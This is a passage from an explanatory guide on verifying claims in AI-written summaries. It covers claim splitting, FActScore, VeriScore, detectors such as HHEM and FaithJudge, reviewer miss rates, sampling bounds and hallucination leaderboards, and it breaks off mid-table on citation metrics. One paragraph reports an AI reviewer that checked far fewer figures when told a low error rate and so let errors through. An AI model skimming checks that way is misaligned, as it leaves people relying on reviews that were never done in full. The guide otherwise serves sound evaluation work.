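| P-204 tripped at 02:10 on 3 March | Note: "tripped at 02:10 on 3 March" | Supported | Keep |
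| Overheating caused the trip | None found | Undeterminable | Replace with "cause not recorded" |
| The operator restarted P-204 at 02:25 | Note: "Operator restarted it at 02:25" | Supported | Keep |
| The restart followed site procedure | None found | Undeterminable | Delete |
| Nobody was injured | Note: "No injury" | Supported | Keep |

The note supports three of the six claims, so the summary scores 50%. If the team's rule also admits the equipment register as evidence, the score is four out of six, or 67%. After the corrections, the text reads:

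> Pump P-204, which the equipment register lists as centrifugal, tripped at 02:10 on 3 March. The cause was not recorded. The operator restarted the pump at 02:25. No one was injured.

The 50% score depends on how the checker divided the text. The second claim contains both a time and a date, and another checker might count them separately. The note supports both, so the score would rise to four out of seven, or 57%, without any change to the summary.

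| How the checker splits the text | Claims | Supported by the note | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim per sentence | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| As in the table above | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Time and date of the trip separated | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Also adding "P-204 is a pump" and "P-204 tripped" | 9 | 6 | 67% |

Automatic tools do split text in the way shown in the last row. Song and colleagues found one that turned a description of Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Trivial claims are nearly always supported, so they raise the score.

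A claim can also contain too much. If a checker treats a population figure, its year and its exclusions as one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates each core statement from its *qualifiers*, such as a time, place or cause, and scores every part. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores were closer to human scores than those of VeriScore, a tool described below, though the average error was only about 4–10% lower.

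Someone who has to sign the monthly report will find the list of unsupported claims more useful than any of these percentages. The list has the same three items in every row except the first, where whole sentences fail the check.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three methods use language models to automate the same steps. They are designed for text that a model writes from memory, so they take evidence from an encyclopedia or a web search rather than a supplied document.

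FActScore came first. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, define the score of one text as its precision:

> precision = claims that the chosen source supports ÷ all claims in the text

A model's FActScore is the average precision of its answers, excluding questions it declines. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source doesn't conflict with itself, and that all claims matter equally. Under the last assumption, "centrifugal" in the pump summary would lower the score as much as "because of overheating". *VetScore* drops that assumption and also rates the harm a claim could do.

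Min and colleagues had people check model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia, claim by claim. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of InstructGPT's claims, 58.3% of ChatGPT's, and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. ChatGPT's figure fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. These systems are long out of date, but one finding still matters for checking. Claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, so a checker who reads only the opening paragraphs will overestimate its accuracy.

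FActScore counts a claim as "not supported" whether Wikipedia contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven failed mainly because the page didn't mention them, including a claim, which may well be true, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities.

Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. It splits an answer into facts, rewrites each one to stand alone, removes those irrelevant to the question and looks up the rest on Google. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE also extracts statements that no search could settle, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV", and these can unfairly lower the score. They also found that the relevance filter removed some claims worth checking.

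Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to avoid this. It extracts only claims about events or states in the real world, leaving out opinions, advice and fiction, and looks each one up on Google. Three raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons. But Song and colleagues had told the raters to choose the list with the least unverifiable content, which favoured VeriScore.

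| Method | Evidence | Claims extracted | If no evidence turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | A chosen source, usually Wikipedia | All | Counts as not supported |
| SAFE | Google results | All, minus those irrelevant to the question | Counts against the text |
| VeriScore | Google results | Only those of a verifiable kind | Counts as unsupported |

The phrase "because of overheating" describes a physical event, so it would pass VeriScore's filter and then fail for lack of evidence. The correct time of the trip would also fail, because a web search won't find the operator's note. Anyone who uses these tools on workplace documents has to replace the web search with a search of the documents themselves.

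When people labelled 320 claims for VeriScore using search results, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into one "unsupported" category because contradictions were rare. That is reasonable for ranking models, but a person correcting a report needs to keep the groups separate, because a contradicted claim is wrong and has to be removed, while an inconclusive one may only need a better search.

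SAFE and VeriScore also reward a text for containing enough facts. They set a target number of supported claims, K, and combine precision with recall:

> recall = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1
>
> F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This can favour the text with more unsupported claims. Suppose K is 20. A short text with 10 claims, 9 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.45, which gives a score of 0.60. A long text with 40 claims, 24 of them supported, has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.75. The long text scores higher even though it has 16 unsupported claims and the short text has 1. Some reward for completeness makes sense when a user asks an open question, but it's a poor fit for an incident report based on three sentences.

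Published results from 2024 show the same effect. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo ranked first on SAFE with 95.0 when K, the target number of facts, was 64, but scored 66.4 when K was 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored 73.5 at the lower target because it gave fewer facts. GPT-4o had the best average VeriScore of 16 models, at 66.5. Its scores ranged from 86.7 on one set of factual prompts to 51.5 on prompts shared by ordinary users.

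### What later studies changed

Many successors aim to make the procedure cheaper to run. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore and, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), combines extraction and checking in roughly one pass of a small model. *EAVer* (2026) checks related claims together and reuses the evidence, so ten claims about one person don't need ten separate searches.

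FaStFact, another successor, takes a shortcut that could be risky for source-based text. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues describe a model that labels a claim directly when its confidence is above 0.995, so that only the remaining claims go to a search. This saves money on well-known facts. But a model's confidence comes from its training, as do many plausible additions, so every claim in a source-based text should still be compared with the source.

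VeriScore is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it with GPT-5. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used it to compare five ways of training models to be more factual, and also tested the score's reliability. When they ran it twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. The choice of evidence affected the scores more than the choice of training method did. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the methods.

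Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's labels. They agreed with each other on 78%, and both thought that 24 of the 300 weren't claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, partly because it gives true and false claims the same label when its search finds nothing. A rejection by such a tool is a reason to check the claim further, and deleting every rejected claim would remove many true statements.

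Amatya and colleagues also found padding, which is claims that were supported but irrelevant to the question. For each method that wrote at length, between 178 and 223 of 490 biographies contained such claims. Filtering them out lowered precision by 4 to 7 points. The researchers' labels suggest that the filter removed too much, so the true effect is probably smaller.

### When only one person knows

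Whether a claim is undeterminable depends on who is checking it. In *MonperrusBench*, the software researcher Martin Monperrus (2026) asked language models for his own biography and marked the errors himself. Of the 33 models in the paper's full ranking (its text gives the number as 29), 13 made no errors that he could find, Grok 4 made nine, and gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

A stranger could have caught some of these errors with enough effort. Several models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009, and his university would have a record of the correct year, 2008. But Grok 4 also listed photography as one of his interests, and he writes that it isn't among his many interests. There is no record to check this against, so he may be the only person who can reject the claim with confidence.

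The ranking reflects the method more than the models. Each model wrote only one biography of the same man, and he counted errors without dividing by the number of claims. This favors short answers, which have fewer claims to get wrong. The shortest answer came from GPT-5-nano, one of the 13 models without errors, and the longest was eight times its length. His memory of his own life is also unlikely to be "perfect", though it's hard to think of a better source on his hobbies.

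The operator is the person who knows about the pump. If the manager adds the operator's account to the file with a name and a date, the report can include it as a sourced claim. A recollection several weeks later is weaker evidence than a log entry from that night, so the wording should show which one the claim is based on.

### What reviewers miss

The procedure depends on the checker noticing errors, and people often miss them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. Among the claims to be checked, the researchers hid 143 with known labels, including 120 with planted errors. The specialists labelled 87 of the 143 correctly (60.8%), fewer than the 120 they would have got right by marking every claim "unsupported".

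The researchers' overall figure combines missed errors with false alarms, but the counts give a range for the missed errors. If the specialists judged all 23 sound claims correctly, they missed 56 of the 120 planted errors. If they judged all 23 incorrectly, they missed 33. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, even though they knew that the work contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

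The specialists then reviewed verdicts and reasons from a series of increasingly capable AI checkers. After three rounds, they judged 90.9% of the hidden claims correctly. When a specialist had been right and the AI checker was wrong, the specialist usually kept the right answer. No group repeated the task without AI help, so part of the gain may come from looking at the same claims more than once.

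*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

Neither study isolates additions that contradict nothing, but there is reason to expect these to be harder to catch. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants had personally experienced hallucinations, and more than half of that group named poor content quality as the main sign. The phrase "in line with site procedure" has no such sign, since it reads like any other incident report. People who rely on poor quality to spot errors also can't know how many well-written ones they have accepted.

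An assertive tone may make factual errors harder for people to notice. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that tone changes how many errors people perceive. In the paper's own tests on long factual answers, AI annotators with checking tools agreed with the correct labels more often than human annotators did. The paper lists fatigue and time limits as possible reasons but doesn't test either.

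### How long checking takes

Checking times vary mainly with how much material someone has to search. Rashkin and colleagues timed their annotators, and Huang and colleagues reported the total hours for 944 claims. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) gives times for debt cases in Los Angeles, where reviewers must confirm that the creditor's papers meet a list of legal requirements. The time for biographies is an estimate based on Min and colleagues' costs of $4 per biography and $15–25 an hour.

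| What people checked | Against what | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot answer (Rashkin and colleagues) | A passage | 73 seconds |
| One news summary (Rashkin and colleagues) | The article | 4.4 minutes |
| One biography, typically 26–41 claims (Min and colleagues) | Wikipedia | Roughly 10–16 minutes |
| One debt case (Worledge and colleagues) | About 55 pages of filings | 14.1 minutes |
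| One claim in a research report (Huang and colleagues) | The scientific literature | About 25 minutes |

The times for chatbot answers and summaries come from experienced annotators who gave yes-or-no judgments. In the pilot, when the annotators were new and had to justify each judgment in writing, a summary took more than 11 minutes. A checker who records evidence for every claim will probably need an amount of time between the two. The 25 minutes for a research claim includes the later rounds of review.

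Few workplaces allow that much time. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on a debt case that took trained research assistants 14 minutes. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had already granted judgment, and 32% contained errors that should have led the court to return the papers for amendment. People wrote those filings, so the errors aren't model additions, but the reviewing task is similar. In a trial with 66 law students, an AI assistant that quoted the relevant pages made review 25.9% faster and 6.0% more accurate.

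Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a formula for how much checking is worthwhile. In his model, a draft contains at most one fault, which takes κ minutes to find on average. Repairing it costs R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later on. If q is the share of drafts with a fault, then:

> worthwhile checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = κ ÷ (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q₀ is about 0.85%, and drafts with a lower fault rate aren't worth checking. At a fault rate of 10%, the best checking time is about 12 minutes. Someone who believes the rate is only 1% will stop after less than a minute and let faults through in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. This saves about 11 minutes of checking per draft, but the average total time, including dealing with missed faults, rises by 33.5 minutes.

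These inputs are invented, and real drafts often contain several faults. Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, not people. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when its instructions gave the true error rate. When they gave a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs.

### Checking a sample

A team with a year of reports may not have time to check every claim, but it can check a random sample. Suppose a share q of all the claims is faulty. The chance of drawing n claims and finding no fault is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

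> (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

Lijo traces the short form to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It's accurate enough for most purposes.

| Claims checked, no fault found | Exact upper limit | 3 ÷ n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Finding no faults in ten claims therefore shows very little, since one in four of the text's claims could still be faulty. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no fault in any of them to show that the rate of faulty drafts is below the 0.85% threshold in his example. Finding one fault in 100 claims, rather than none, raises the upper limit on the fault rate from 3% to about 4.7%.

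The sample has to be random, which can be done by numbering all the claims and using a spreadsheet to select from them. People tend to pick claims that are easy to look up, and additions with no record behind them are the hardest. Claims from the same report also tend to share faults, so a hundred claims spread over twelve reports are better evidence about the year's reports than a hundred from one. If the model or the prompt changes, earlier samples no longer apply.

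The formula also assumes that the checker catches every fault in the sample. If the checker catches only a share d of them, the limit becomes about 3 ÷ (n × d). With a detection rate of one third, the upper end of what the doctors achieved, the limit is about 9% when the checker finds no faults in 100 claims. A team can estimate its own d by planting a few known additions in the sample, as Huang and colleagues did, and counting how many the checker marks.

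Sampling estimates a rate across many claims but can't confirm any particular one. The pump summary has only six claims, and an insurer may act on one of them, so someone should check all six.

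## Automatic checkers and published hallucination rates

Few teams can check every claim by hand, so many use software to flag statements that a source doesn't support. Similar software produces many of the "hallucination rates" that companies publish for language models. Its errors can therefore affect both which statements are flagged and how models compare.

### How detectors work

Early detectors were mostly *entailment classifiers*, which estimate whether one piece of text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes SummaC, a tool that compares the sentences of a summary with those of the document and combines the results. SummaC can miss an inference that needs two sentences of the document. For example, the pump's fifteen minutes out of service can be inferred only from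 the trip and restart times together. AlignScore, a later tool, compares larger chunks of text.

A *trained scorer* learns from texts with known hallucinations. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, makes one called HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. HHEM takes a source and a summary and returns a number between 0 and 1. Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. The open version is very small and takes little compute to run. But one number for a whole summary doesn't show which statement contains the hallucination.

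A *model judge* is a general language model prompted with the source and the text and asked whether the source supports the text. It needs no special training. Some tests combine several judges because a model may favour its own answers.

In FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues' own method, a model judges a summary after seeing other summaries of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations. With more of these examples, the model caught more hallucinations and raised slightly more false alarms.

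*Attention monitors* work inside the model while it writes. For each new word, a model calculates attention weights, which control how much it draws on each earlier word. *The Map of Misbelief* proposes that a model giving little weight to the source while writing a word is probably relying on stored knowledge. The useful weights are in different places in different models, so a monitor built for one model usually fails on another. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that ignores the numbering of a model's internal parts, so it also works on models it wasn't built for. This monitor can produce a score after every word, which lets a developer stop an answer partway through, and it added 6–8% to the running time of a 13-billion-parameter model.

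LEMON's accuracy is still modest. On source-based tasks from RAGTruth it scored 69.4, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best alternative, which used the model's own word probabilities, scored 59.8. The six models in that test had at most 13 billion parameters, and another language model supplied some of the labels. Like context-aware decoding, LEMON works only for developers who run the model themselves.

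Detectors that ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ are weak at checking answers based on a source passage. In *The Map of Misbelief*, one such method, *semantic entropy*, was the best at catching false answers to questions without a source, but it did badly when a passage contradicted itself or lacked the answer. On self-contradictory passages it scored 0.47 for one Qwen model, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, while a method based on attention to the input scored 0.72. The model apparently gave much the same answer each time.

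### What detectors do with a true addition

None of these detectors has access to the plant's equipment register, and the operator's note alone provides no evidence to distinguish "centrifugal" from "because of overheating".

| Detector | How it treats "centrifugal" |
|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | Should flag it, because the note neither implies nor contradicts it |
| Trained scorer | Depends on whether the training labels counted harmless additions as errors |
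| Model judge | Should flag it under a strict prompt, but may let it through because it sounds right |
| Judge with examples | Tends to follow the examples, so lenient labels make a lenient judge |
| Attention monitor | May flag it if the model gave the note little weight, whether or not it is true |

FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 FaithBench summaries that people had labelled "benign", but only 74 of the 396 labelled "unwanted". A buyer who welcomes added background may be happy with that, but those 50 passes are misses under a strict rule that counts every unsupported addition as an error.

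Tamber and colleagues excluded the benign and questionable summaries from FaithJudge's headline accuracy of 84%. This figure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of hallucinated texts that the detector catches and the share of faithful texts that it passes. If benign summaries count as errors, the share caught falls from 81% to 74%, and balanced accuracy falls to about 80%.

### Detectors on hard cases

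FaithBench reported that even the best detectors scored near 50%. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, as does flagging everything.

The researchers had chosen articles on which detectors often disagreed. When detectors split evenly on a summary, half of them are wrong whatever the truth is. This selection would therefore produce scores of roughly 50%, so the scores don't show how often detectors fail on ordinary text. They do show that the leading detectors of the time often disagreed about a set of real summaries.

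Tamber and colleagues ran newer detectors on FaithBench and three other collections. The table gives the detectors' balanced accuracy in judging whole summaries, with the average for the three other collections in the middle column.

| Detector | Other collections | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 70.1% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a larger trained scorer | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 80.2% | 65.9% |
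| o3-mini-high as a judge | 77.0% | 68.8% |

HHEM is at a disadvantage on FaithBench because it was one of the detectors whose disagreements were used to select the articles. Splitting the summaries into claims before checking them raised its score to 66.7%.

With annotated examples, o3-mini-high rose from 68.8% to FaithJudge's 84%. That is a large gain, but the judge had nine labelled summaries of the article in question, and none would exist for last night's pump note. A team could label summaries of older notes and use those as examples, though Tamber and colleagues didn't test that.

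More recent detectors still miss many hallucinated answers. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a page that collects published results, lists scores from March 2026. An entry under Vectara's name was right every time it flagged an answer, but it caught only 26.9% of the hallucinated ones. A newer method, RT4CHART, caught 71.8%, and 84.5% of its flags were right. Monperrus reports a better result for frontier models as judges, an F1 score of 0.93, but on the much narrower task of detecting known errors about one man's life. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught.

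### Why most flags can be wrong

A checker can be fairly accurate and still raise more false alarms than correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported, a checker that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 40 sentences correctly and 95 incorrectly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Supported | 95 | 855 | 950 |
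| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are correct, or about 30%, even though the checker's balanced accuracy is 85%, about the same as FaithJudge's. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are nineteen times as many supported sentences as unsupported ones.

The checker is still useful. A person who reviews the 135 flagged sentences and judges each correctly removes four-fifths of the errors after reading less than a seventh of the text. About 1.2% of the unflagged sentences are unsupported, compared with 5% of the full text. But a reader who treats the unflagged sentences as verified won't catch the ten errors the checker missed.

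How often a flag is right depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 sentences were unsupported, the same checker would produce 8 true flags and 99 false ones, so about 7% of its flags would be right. With 250 unsupported sentences, 73% would be right. As models improve, users of an unchanged checker will therefore spend more of their time on false flags.

The same arithmetic distorts published rates. This checker would report a hallucination rate of 13.5% for a text in which the true rate is 5%. In general:

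> reported rate = (share of errors caught × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

A second model with a true rate of 10% would get a reported rate of 17%. It makes twice as many errors as the first, but its published figure is only about a quarter higher. Anyone who knows how the checker performs on similar text can work backwards:

> true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of errors caught − false alarm rate)

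For the first model, that gives (0.135 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%.

### Vectara's summary test

Vectara's *hallucination leaderboard* is the best-known ranking of models by how faithfully they summarise. The original version used about 1,000 articles, half of them shorter than about 217 words. By April 2025 the top models had hallucination rates of around 1%, too close together to tell the models apart.

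In November 2025 Vectara introduced a harder test with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or fragments of words). The articles cover subjects such as law, medicine and finance, and about half are complex texts, like a reference manual for an electronic device. Vectara instructs each model to summarise using only the passage, without inferring or drawing on its own knowledge. It also limits each summary to 20% of the original's length and gives the model a set sentence for refusing when it can't summarise the text. The published rate is the share of summaries that HHEM scores below 0.5. It excludes refusals, so Vectara also publishes how often each model answers.

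The rates were much higher than before. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 were all above 10%. Later figures are sparser. Lenz, a claim-checking site, says the March 2026 leaderboard listed Amazon's Nova Micro at 5.5%. DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* gives May 2026 as the latest update, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

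HHEM gives one verdict per summary, so a rate of 13.6% means that 13.6% of the summaries failed, not that 13.6% of the statements were unsupported. If every summary contained ten claims, and a single unsupported claim were enough to fail it, an error rate of about 1.5% per claim would produce the same figure.

The detector is the weakest part of the test. Vectara built it, sells it and uses it to score everyone's models. The leaderboard uses a newer, commercial version, which according to DEV.co may perform differently from the open one that Tamber and colleagues tested. The lowest score on the board, 3.3%, includes any false alarms, which suggests that they are rare, at least for that model's summaries. Misses are harder to judge. A detector that caught only 26.9% of hallucinated texts, like the Vectara entry in Wizwand's list, would report a rate of 13.6% if about half the summaries contained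 hallucinations. This calculation shows how far off a published rate could be, but it doesn't estimate Gemini's true rate, because the Wizwand results come from different texts and perhaps another version of the detector.

Vectara's older ranking also differs from the order that human labels give. Tamber and colleagues compared the two for the ten models in FaithBench and found that Vectara's ranking put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order. FaithJudge got 6 wrong, and a random order would get about 22 wrong. The human labels cover only the 75 difficult articles, which accounts for some of the mismatch.

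The test also differs greatly from some workplace tasks. The operator's note, for example, is 15 words long, so Vectara's length limit would allow a summary of only three words.

### Three tests that measure something else

**FACTS Grounding** is Google's test of whether a model's answers use only information from a long document. It averages the verdicts of three judge models, originally GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The published figure is a success rate, and Lenz reports an early leading score of 83.6%, for Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental. FACTS has since grown into a wider set of tests. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google both built the benchmark and has the top-scoring model. Google keeps some of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

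**HalluHard** (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests long answers written from memory or with web search, without a supplied document. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and a model asks two follow-up questions after each one. Outside programming, answers must cite sources, and a judge checks up to five claims per answer against them. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, one invented package or function makes the whole answer fail, so the average over the four subjects combines failure rates for claims with failure rates for whole answers.

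Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest rate in the February 2026 paper, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking had 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These rates are high partly because Fan and colleagues deliberately asked about obscure material. To check the judge, two people spent around ten hours labelling some 120 claims about research papers. On whether a source supported a claim, the judge agreed with them 87.9% of the time, slightly less often than they agreed with each other (92.5%).

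**AA-Omniscience** asks short factual questions and gives credit for knowing when not to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, collected 6,000 questions on 42 topics for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company's hallucination rate uses an unusual denominator:

> hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

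The rate therefore covers only the questions that the model didn't get right. A separate net score rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that had become too easy, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model with limited knowledge, is next at 8%.

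If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and left 9% unanswered or half-answered. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%. The second row of the table shows a hypothetical model that knows little and usually declines to answer.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | AA-Omniscience rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
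|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (estimated) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Cautious small model (invented) | 10 | 7 | 83 | 8% | 41% |

The small model scores seven times better on the official rate, but a person who reads one of its answers is about three times as likely to be misled. Both calculations are correct, though most people who see a "hallucination rate" probably take it to mean the figure in the last column.

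### One model, many rates

The published figures for GPT-5 show that a hallucination rate means little on its own. They come from TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*, Vectara, Fan and colleagues, and the launch results in Artificial Analysis (2025).

| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara, old version | Summaries with unsupported content, mostly of short articles | 1.4% |
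| Vectara, new version | The same, for longer and harder articles | Above 10% |
| HalluHard, no web search | Claims without support in the cited source, and faulty programming answers | 71.8% |
| AA-Omniscience, first version | Wrong answers among questions it didn't get right | Above 84% |

Rankings also change between benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience when that benchmark appeared, at 28%, but the third-highest of 17 entries in HalluHard, at 79.5%. This is probably because AA-Omniscience counts declining as a success when a model can't answer correctly, while HalluHard asks for a full answer with citations and checks the claims in it. A small model can do well on AA-Omniscience by declining questions it can't answer, but HalluHard requires it to write about papers it can barely recall.

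Summarizing requires a different skill, which is staying within the supplied text. Fan and colleagues argue that this is largely a matter of following instructions, and therefore a poor measure of a model's general tendency to hallucinate. But it is the skill a user needs for a source-based task, so Vectara's test and FACTS Grounding are closer to the monthly pump report than the other two are. Neither shows what a model does with a three-sentence note, however.

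Published scores also depend on the model's settings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI raised some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores soon after release, and that the announcement describes its scores as "the maximum at any effort". Someone who uses the default setting may get worse results. A published rate is most useful when it is reported with the model version, effort setting, prompt, detector and treatment of refusals.

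Model makers can also train on test questions, deliberately or by accident. To check for this, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions. The scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, so the public questions don't seem to have given anyone a significant advantage.

### Do reasoning models add more?

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The claim that they hallucinate more goes back at least to early 2025, when Vectara reported that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated more than DeepSeek V3. Vectara's results from November 2025 seemed to confirm the claim.

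OpenAI's own figures support the claim for one generation of models. In biographies written without web access, about 24% of o3's claims and 38% of o4-mini's were wrong, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering. But GPT-5's thinking version was wrong on only 3.7% of claims, so reasoning alone can't explain the high rates for o3 and o4-mini. With web access, the rates were about 1% for GPT-5 thinking and between 5% and 6% for o3.

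Comparing two different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they also differ in size and training. Switching reasoning on and off in the same model is a better test. Fan and colleagues did this in HalluHard, without web search:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | 76.8% |

Reasoning lowered hallucination rates for the two OpenAI models but made no real difference for DeepSeek's. Increasing the reasoning effort didn't reliably lower rates further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

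A model can make more errors even when its hallucination rate barely changes. On legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 46.2% at low effort and 44.8% at high effort, but at high effort it cited more sources and made more claims. Multiplying each rate by the number of claims checked gives about 550 unsupported claims at low effort and 650 at high effort. The real gap may be wider, because Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims per answer.

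HalluHard gives models no document to work from, so it is weak evidence about how they summarize. FaithJudge's ranking covers source-based tasks, and several reasoning models do well on it. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9.78% for a later version of DeepSeek R1 and 12.52% for o3-mini-high, compared with 15.85% for GPT-4o. The judge is o3-mini-high itself, so its own score may be biased. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, compared 37 models on both factual errors and departures from the source, and ranked GPT-5's thinking version first.

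This doesn't support a general rule that reasoning models add more, and it leaves Vectara's November results without a full explanation. A model that reasons first may draw more conclusions from the passage and put them in the summary, although the prompt forbids inference. Or its summaries may contain more claims, any one of which can make a summary fail. A team can test this on its own documents by summarising the same thirty notes with reasoning on and off, then counting the unsupported claims in each set and calculating their share of all claims.

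## Whether citations make additions checkable

A citation shows the reader where to check a statement, while a detector's flag only marks it as doubtful. If the pump summary links the word "centrifugal" to the equipment register, the manager can check it in a minute. How much the link helps depends on how the system chose it, whether the linked page supports the statement, and whether anyone opens it.

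### How systems attach sources

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of attaching a source to a statement. The methods differ mainly in when the system searches for sources.

- **Citing from memory while writing.** A model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes any other text, so the result looks like a reference whether or not the work exists.
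- **Retrieving first.** This is retrieval-augmented generation, with numbered passages that the model cites as it writes. Some systems also let the model search again partway through.
- **Finding a source afterwards.** The model writes its answer, and the system then looks for a passage that matches each sentence.

The last method can make an unverifiable addition look sourced, because the search can attach a general maintenance guide to "because of overheating". To the reader, that numbered link looks exactly like a link to the operator's note.

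### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define the two standard measures:

> citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements about the world
>
> citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Each sentence counts as one statement, and the "according to" test determines whether a source supports it. Both recall and precision are needed, because a system that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

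A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's citations together fully support it and none does so alone. The invented answer below has five sentences and six citations to the operator's note, the equipment register, a general guide to pump faults and the site's restart procedure.

| Sentence | Citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
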